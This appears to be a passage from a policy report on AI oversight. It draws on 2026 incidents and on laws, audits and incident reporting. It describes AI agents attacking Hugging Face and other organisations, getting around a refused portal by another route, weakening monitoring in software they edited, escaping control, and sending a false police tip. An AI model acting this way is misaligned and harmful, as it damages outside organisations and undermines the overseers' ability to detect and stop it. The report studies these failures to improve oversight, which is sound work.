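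The intervention was less impressive because the run continued during the review, which made the full response time closer to three hours than to 18 minutes. The incident still counts as a success compared with the others in the table, but an agent working at machine speed could do a lot of damage in three hours.

Limiting access can also help. The model that OpenAI had to pause, which was built to work alone for very long periods, was only in limited, monitored internal use. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's explanation that this let it find and deal with problems its tests had missed. A small release gives a failure fewer chances to do harm before someone catches it, though it doesn't make monitors more accurate.

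### Missing monitors

OpenAI's later replay suggests that the lack of a working monitor explains much of the Hugging Face case. OpenAI also found that its system for reviewing agents' actions in products would have flagged many of the dangerous steps.

A monitor that read single agents could probably have found the problem, though watching the group would have shown how large it was. One agent's written reasoning described attacking an outside company as "arguably unauthorized". Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity specialist at Monash University quoted in The Indian Express, says that none of the agents looked suspicious individually and that the danger emerged only at the level of the group. His account doesn't fit the agents' written reasoning and is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding about its review system.

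Anthropic had records of its own incidents but had not examined most of them, and it monitored this traffic only by sampling. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on 21 July, Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that it found three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that brought the total to four, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

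Agents can also create gaps in monitoring. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened monitoring in software they were editing, but not the monitors watching the agents themselves. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* omits this distinction.

Missing monitors don't explain every failure, however. A security tool caught the agents on 27 June, two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and people had identified Robodebt's fault before the scheme began.

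### Unclear limits of authority

A monitor also needs a specification of what an agent is allowed to do. Arora argues that many organisations deploy agents without one, so their monitors check agents against "a vague, unwritten sense of 'good behaviour'".

The police tip fits this explanation best. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. A false murder tip could be destructive, but someone would have to judge that the word applied to this form.

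Clear instructions are not always enough either. In another incident that ITmedia describes, Anthropic had told the same model to fill in a form without sending it. The model sent it by mistake because it expected another confirmation page first. So a rule against sending forms would have made the false tip less likely but would not have ruled it out. A technical block on sending them would have been more reliable.

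In the Medicare case, the portal refused the agent's request and the agent found another way in. Arora thinks a monitor should treat this sequence as a warning sign. The rule is useful because nobody has to list every forbidden action in advance. It would also produce false alarms, since an agent that can't open a public report may properly look for a copy elsewhere.

The limits set in the tests that led to Anthropic's three breaches wrongly assumed that the models had no internet access. The Next Web reports that the company had told its models they were in a simulation without it, but a configuration error had connected them. A model that believed this could attack a real company while thinking it was obeying the rules. But in a later assessment, Anthropic described some of the models' behaviour as reckless and concluded that they had also tended to disregard or misread evidence that they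 were on the real internet. Correcting the configuration would have prevented the breaches but would not have changed that tendency.

Unclear limits explain less about the Hugging Face attack. Some agents refused to take part because they recognised it as unethical, and others had doubts but continued. The staff's authority seems to have been less clear than the agents'. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that its staff lacked clear rules on these points in June.

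### Alerts that nobody had to act on

Before the Hugging Face attack, the team that saw the agents' messages in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July each had part of the evidence, but nobody appears to have been responsible for putting it together.

The same problem can affect an organisation that receives a warning. OpenAI's email to Services Australia waited in an inbox that staff checked once a day. A daily check may be enough for ordinary tips from the public, but a company with evidence of a government breach could have called a named security officer.

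It is less clear whether this happened at Anthropic. In a published letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked the company whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic during its tests and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing" the logs. According to the letter, Anthropic had not answered an earlier version of the question. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether anyone was responsible.

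Robodebt is the clearest counterexample, because warnings about it reached officials whose job included acting on them. Assigning a responsible person would have changed little if that person still had to meet the same targets and answer to the same superiors. In September, by contrast, OpenAI had someone ready to respond within minutes but lacked a stop mechanism that worked as expected.

### Slow disclosure

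Slow disclosure can prolong the harm from an incident, even though it doesn't cause the incident. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a weakness and Services Australia did not, so the agency could not fix it. Someone else could have used the same weakness in the meantime.

Disclosure also helps other companies find their own failures. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to begin the review that uncovered its three breaches. Anthropic reported them nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI had waited as long as it did with Medicare, Anthropic might not have begun its review until October.

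Companies have a reason to wait before reporting an incident, since an early report may be wrong, but they can tell the affected organisation what they know while they check the rest. That organisation may hold the missing evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, and Hugging Face's reply helped establish what had happened. Checking the facts could account for the nine or ten days between Anthropic's discovery of the police tip and its call to Philadelphia, but the police called the overall delay unacceptable.

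Robodebt's victims had been complaining in public since early in the scheme, so faster disclosure of the harm would not have prevented most of it. The secrecy of the legal advice mattered more to them, because if the government had published it in 2014, people could have used it to challenge their debts from the start.

### What the known cases leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic found many of their incidents by searching old records, so a company that never searched would appear safer. METR documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

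The known cases can't provide a failure rate either. Three breaches in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but that figure covers only tests in which the models could have reached the internet, and it counts only the breaches that reviewers recognised. The known detection times are probably too short as well, because a 2026 incident that takes two years to discover can't be among the known cases yet.

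Publicity affects which cases researchers can study in detail. The Medicare breach embarrassed a government, and a senator's request led to the release of almost 100 pages of emails and messages. A small business in the same position might receive a short notice and tell nobody. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic did not name outside organisations in its October account, partly because some had asked it not to.

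Companies also wrote most of the accounts of their own failures. The Robodebt commission could compel officials to testify, and the Medicare documents record the government's own mistakes. For the Hugging Face incident, the main outside check is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which is based on six days of work at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the three investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the sighting in May, the alert in June and the response to the outage, so OpenAI remains the main source on why its staff did not act sooner.

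What happened two weeks later makes the alert of 27 June look clearer than it was, and OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff had investigated and found harmless. Letting the run continue was careless if there had been only five, but if there had been 5,000, the staff may have let it continue because doing so had almost always been right. In that case, the company would first have needed to reduce the false alarms.

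## What laws require of developers and deployers

Most laws on AI oversight require organisations to follow procedures, such as keeping logs or publishing a safety plan. They rarely specify how many failures those procedures must catch. The EU has the most detailed rules but has postponed many of them. In the US, a few states regulate the largest developers, and Congress is still considering several bills.

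### Who does what under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to *high-risk* systems, including many used in hiring, education, policing and decisions about public benefits. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
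| 12 (logging) | Developer | Build the system to record relevant events automatically | How much of the log anyone reads |
| 14 (human oversight) | Developer | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | How many errors those people must catch |
| 26 (use) | Deployer | Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep logs for at least six months; suspend use and report if it seems to pose a risk | How many cases one overseer may handle |
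| 72 (monitoring after sale) | Developer | Follow a plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | How much data deployers must share |
| 73 (serious incidents) | Developer | Report to the national authority within 15 days of learning of the incident, 10 days for a death, or 2 days for a widespread incident or disruption of critical infrastructure | How soon the developer must discover it |

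Article 26 would help the caseworker in the first section, whose office made her refer every claim with a score above 80. It requires overseers to have authority, so the office would probably have to let her clear a claim she knew was sound. The Polish clerks who could hardly change a profile would have had a similar argument. But an office could give a trained caseworker far too many claims and still argue that it had complied. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, though the Act doesn't specify how much.

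The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for decisions whose results take longer to appear. An employer may need a year to find out whether its new staff perform well, and by then it could have deleted the records of how the system ranked them.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the division of work between developer and deployer fits badly with the causes of automation bias. The developer has to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where the developer doesn't control the workload or targets. A breach would also be hard to prove. To show that someone relied too much on a system, an authority often needs to know what the right decision would have been, which is unknown for many decisions.

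Some of the worst failures would probably fall outside these rules. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt's income averaging might not have counted as AI. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, which is when most of the agent incidents of 2026 happened.

The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a lift. There is therefore no record yet of how well organisations comply. Systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

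Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

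### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover internal use of the models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

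The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack probably didn't qualify on that ground. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. Two California bills deal with assessors. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 provided for private bodies to certify developers under state supervision, and AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors.

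Reporting deadlines would have shortened some of the delays in the previous section, but not the longest part of them. For the Medicare breach, a 15-day limit would have cut OpenAI's 83-day delay to about 69 days at most, and a 72-hour limit to about 57. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach, and a reporting deadline starts only when the developer knows of an incident. These state laws also require developers to report to state officials, who may not be the people running the damaged system.

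### The White House accord and California's lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees for safety. It has no legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It will be easy to tell whether developers have hired auditors, but they can meet the deadline before those auditors have checked anything.

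California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

The two claims rest on older, general laws. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the first as an unfair competition claim, which includes allegedly misleading statements about safety. The second treats OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though this figure is not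 a count of confirmed attacks.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 violations, the total would be $200,000, less than half of what OpenAI spends each day searching its old records for similar incidents. The court could count many more, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

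A court order could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. A judge would then have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring, a question SB 53 leaves largely to developers.

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has added. The first point is fair, since Anthropic's models broke into other organisations too, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI ran the test without adequate monitoring. Part of the state's evidence is also weak. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that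 its agents could disable monitoring, but OpenAI says this did not affect the monitors watching the agents themselves. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier developers. The table combines Hashim and colleagues' comparison of them with the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which covers the first version of the FRONTIER Act.

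| Bill | Who assesses | Who can stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers licensed by the government | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | July version: barred new state duties on audits, transparency and incident reports; November version: leaves them in place |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, before release or in an emergency | Leaves them in place |
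| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The government, by refusing the approval a model needs before release | Leaves them in place |

The July version of FRONTIER would give the Secretary a real but narrow power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

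Private verifiers would assess only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. They could examine unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophe to the Secretary. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a verifier could have referred it on time but after it had ended. A referral might prevent another attack, but only the developer's own monitors and staff could have interrupted this one.

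Less serious problems are harder to act on. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July version gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. A reporting channel matters because OpenAI employees saw the agents' forbidden messages weeks before the attack. Politico reported that the rewritten bill would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

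Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. It would let the government set safety standards, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and require specified levels of human oversight. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency powers would start almost immediately.

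An assessor needs enough staff as well as legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different proposal, in which a government centre must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and developers may go ahead if the centre misses a deadline. The review constrains developers only as far as the centre can keep up. MONITOR avoids this weakness by requiring approval, but a shortage of reviewers would then delay safe models too.

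A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, concerns developers' ability to stop their systems. A supporter quoted in *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, claims that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. This is roughly right, because the EU's Article 14 will require a stop function only in high-risk systems, not in frontier models generally. The bill would also require developers to preserve forensic records, which would help investigators reconstruct a failure.

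None of these bills is law yet. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### What happened when New York City required audits

The best evidence on compliance comes from New York City's Local Law 144, a narrower law that has been in operation for longer. The city has enforced it since July 2023, and it covers certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results, and notify candidates.

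For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites and job postings of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

Some of the 95% of employers may not have broken the law. They may not have used such tools, and the law lets employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its score replaces human judgement, outweighs every other criterion or overrules the other evidence. An employer can conclude that it needs no audit because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. But in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a biased AI changed who got jobs even though people mostly ignored its advice.

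Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected each group at least 80% as often as the most favoured group, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

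Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit of the city's enforcement found that the responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Employers that skip the notice also make complaints less likely, because applicants may not know the tool exists.

The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real, the department had detected about 6% of them. The true rate may have been higher, because some may not have been violations, but a company that ignored the law had little reason to expect enforcement.

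Frontier laws avoid part of this problem because regulators can identify the few companies large enough to be covered. Regulators will find it harder to check what happens inside those companies. Anyone can look at a website and see that an audit report is missing, but the developer may be the only one who knows about an unreported incident.

### The steps that laws leave open

The main laws and bills deal very unevenly with the steps between a failure and a fix:

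| Rules | Coverage | Detection | Alert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Systems must keep logs, but nobody has to review a set share | No minimum rate | Deployers must assign competent overseers, with no time limit for reaching them | Systems must have a stop function, and deployers must suspend risky ones |
| SB 53 | Left to the developer's plan | No minimum rate | Incidents must reach the state within 15 days of discovery | The state can seek fines, but the law gives it no power to stop a model |
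| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Verifiers can examine any records at the largest developers | Verifiers judge whether overall risk is acceptable | Verifiers refer imminent catastrophes within 72 hours | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model |

The biggest gap in these laws is in how well monitors must detect failures. A company could meet the EU's logging rule with a monitor that missed nine failures out of ten, as long as the log recorded the events. Lawmakers have good reasons not to write a single detection rate into a statute, since the right rate for a hospital differs from the right rate for a coding agent, and a company could raise its score by choosing easy tests. But without any measurement of detection, a regulator can't tell from a company's plan whether it works.

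The alert and response columns mostly cover messages between organisations. None of the three sets of rules specifies how quickly an alert must reach someone inside the company who can stop the system. All three would therefore have left it to OpenAI to prevent delays like the one in its September escape.

### Do mandates slow useful systems?

Rules can do harm by delaying systems that help people. Suppose an AI tool would find 20 extra cancers a year at a group of hospitals. If a new approval process delayed it by six months, the hospitals would miss about ten cancers that the tool would have found. This kind of harm is easy to overlook because nobody investigates what a delayed system would have prevented.

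Industry groups also object to rules that vary from place to place. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. This is a good argument for consistent rules, but not for weak ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replies that Congress could adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard.

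FRONTIER's thresholds would exempt nearly all small companies from outside verification. But under the EU's Article 26, a small recruitment agency that uses a high-risk system has duties as a deployer. It may have nobody to assign as a trained overseer except the person already using the system.

Not all large developers oppose mandates. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER bill in September, including the audit requirement. This suggests the company considered the cost bearable, though the bill at that time would also have replaced several state laws, which gave OpenAI another reason to like it.

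Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that controls can speed up adoption. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network expects developers that can monitor and shut down their agents to release them faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. OpenAI's 11-day pause after the September escape fits his argument, since better containment and a reliable shutdown mechanism might have shortened it. But a company that expected the controls to save time would have a reason to build them without a law. The stronger case for a mandate is that much of the harm falls on outsiders, such as Hugging Face and Services Australia, who had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

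How much a rule delays a release also depends on when the rule applies. Keeping logs and reporting incidents takes staff time but doesn't hold up a release, whereas an approval requirement can delay every model, including the safe ones. Requiring approval is easiest to justify when a failure would be severe and hard to reverse. For a system whose mistakes people can easily find and correct, a duty to monitor it after release would usually be less of a burden.

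## Independent audits and incident reporting

Companies usually choose and pay their outside auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how much this matters, from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

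Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and smoke. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it typically cost to collect and test the samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

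The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them to work under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings.
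4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges re-measured a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

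Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations under the new ones. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the incentives, not just from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. However, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference in average pollution, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped.

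The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when it found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than 10 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, an auditor paid from a central pool would still want to please the plant if the plant could choose a different auditor the next year. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits, very tentatively, at $7,300. The results cover only two years, and the colleges might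 eventually collude with the auditors.

### Which features carry over to AI

Central payment should be the easiest feature to copy, since it requires only a fund and someone other than the developer to run it. Random assignment is harder for the most capable AI models because few organisations can assess them, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. With so few assessors, each may expect to be assigned the same developer again the next year, and so still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Random assignment looks more practical for hiring tools or credit scores, which many more people can audit.

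Re-checks could work well, because even a fairly small sample can expose repeated falsification. If each reading has a 20% chance of being re-measured, an auditor who falsifies 10 readings has an 89% chance that at least one of them will be re-measured (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). AI audits have an advantage over pollution audits because a second assessor can read exactly the same transcripts as the first, whereas the smoke from a chimney has gone by the next visit. The second assessor would need the same access, though, and the developer would have to preserve the records.

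An accuracy bonus for auditors works only if there is an agreed way to measure what they report. Gujarat's limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and re-checkers measured them in the same way. Nobody has an equivalent unit for the risk that a company's AI agents will escape its control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI and notes that most AI risk standards predate such systems. Until assessors agree on a method, a developer may be able to choose a lenient test even if it can't choose a lenient auditor.

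Gujarat's auditors could have measured the pollution properly but often chose not to, whereas an AI assessor with perfect incentives may still miss a failure that nobody knows how to detect. Better reports may also make little difference unless someone can act on them, and few regulators can currently order a frontier developer to stop, as the previous section showed.

### What AI assessors have seen so far

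METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

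The companies did have other kinds of influence. Before approving the use of its information, any company could have withdrawn without readers knowing. Companies could also redact confidential information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

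This degree of editorial freedom did not become standard. A month later, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the system cards it writes itself include outside assessors' findings "where possible and relevant".

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, took part in the review of the Hugging Face attack. METR says the review's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The reviewers also could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

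OpenAI initially planned for the outside reviewers to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the reviewers had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A short visit can therefore leave outside reviewers dependent on the same kind of automated reading that the company uses.

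### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length.

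| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would reveal it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed; a second assessment is not yet settled |
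| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

OpenAI chose all four, and Mother Jones reports that in many cases the company can approve each member of the team. The plants in Gujarat, by contrast, lost the power to choose their auditors.

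Payment is a smaller problem, at least for METR, which states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its assessments. It does accept free access and tokens, and the investigators estimate that the Hugging Face review alone used about $400,000 worth. An assessor that refuses a fee can still depend on the developer for everything it needs to do the work. Goodfire has a different kind of tie. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

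Assessors' access is the most disputed point. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These limits could hide the kind of failure that preceded the Hugging Face attack, when several groups of staff each knew part of what was happening. An assessor who saw only the agents' transcripts would have missed the staff's role, but access to staff messages might have let the assessor combine what each group knew.

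Developers' rights to redact audit reports vary. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

### Are these assessments independent?

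Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an investigation can't be truly independent when the company has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. Three former OpenAI safety researchers, who were closely involved with the Hugging Face review, say the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, and thezvi thinks the firings may discourage other employees from speaking openly to assessors. He also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

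The assessors concede much of this but argue that limited access is still useful if they disclose its limits. METR says its pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, but it stands by its conclusions and wants clearer rules on what companies must disclose in future. Apollo says it will list the questions it could not assess and explain how redactions affect its findings. It can also report when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

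Assessors who depend on a developer's cooperation are more credible when they report problems than when they report none. If METR reports a serious failure in an OpenAI model, readers have little reason to suspect bias in OpenAI's favour. If it reports none, the model may be safe, but the assessment may also have been too narrow or lacked a relevant document. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments protect against blind spots, but that protection is only partial when the developer decides what the assessors examine.

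### Near misses in aviation

Even an assessor with full access visits only some companies some of the time. Employees and users work with the systems every day, so an oversight regime also needs a way for them to report what they notice.

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets crews, controllers and mechanics share reports of such near misses across the industry.

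NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines. NASA removes names before sharing reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within 10 days, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI reporting system should likewise separate the people who collect reports from the people who punish violations.

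AI developers also make mistakes that others could avoid repeating. ITPro traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by one testing firm. A shared report on the first incident might have prompted the other companies to check their own tests.

Aviation's incident reporting system would be difficult to copy for AI. An FAA-style waiver of penalties protects people from the regulator, which is mainly what pilots need, but it wouldn't restrain employers, whom AI researchers may fear more. There are also few frontier AI companies, and their incidents are distinctive, so removing a name from a report may not hide who made it. Voluntary reports also can't provide failure rates, because nobody knows how many near misses went unreported.

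### Drug reports, health records and AI devices

Drug regulators have the same problem. For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied heavily on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report side effects. Such reports can reveal a rare reaction, but they don't show how many people took the drug without harm. In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a system that would actively look for problems. That system, Sentinel, searches insurance and medical records covering many millions of patients. The organisations that hold the records keep them, run the FDA's queries themselves and return summaries.

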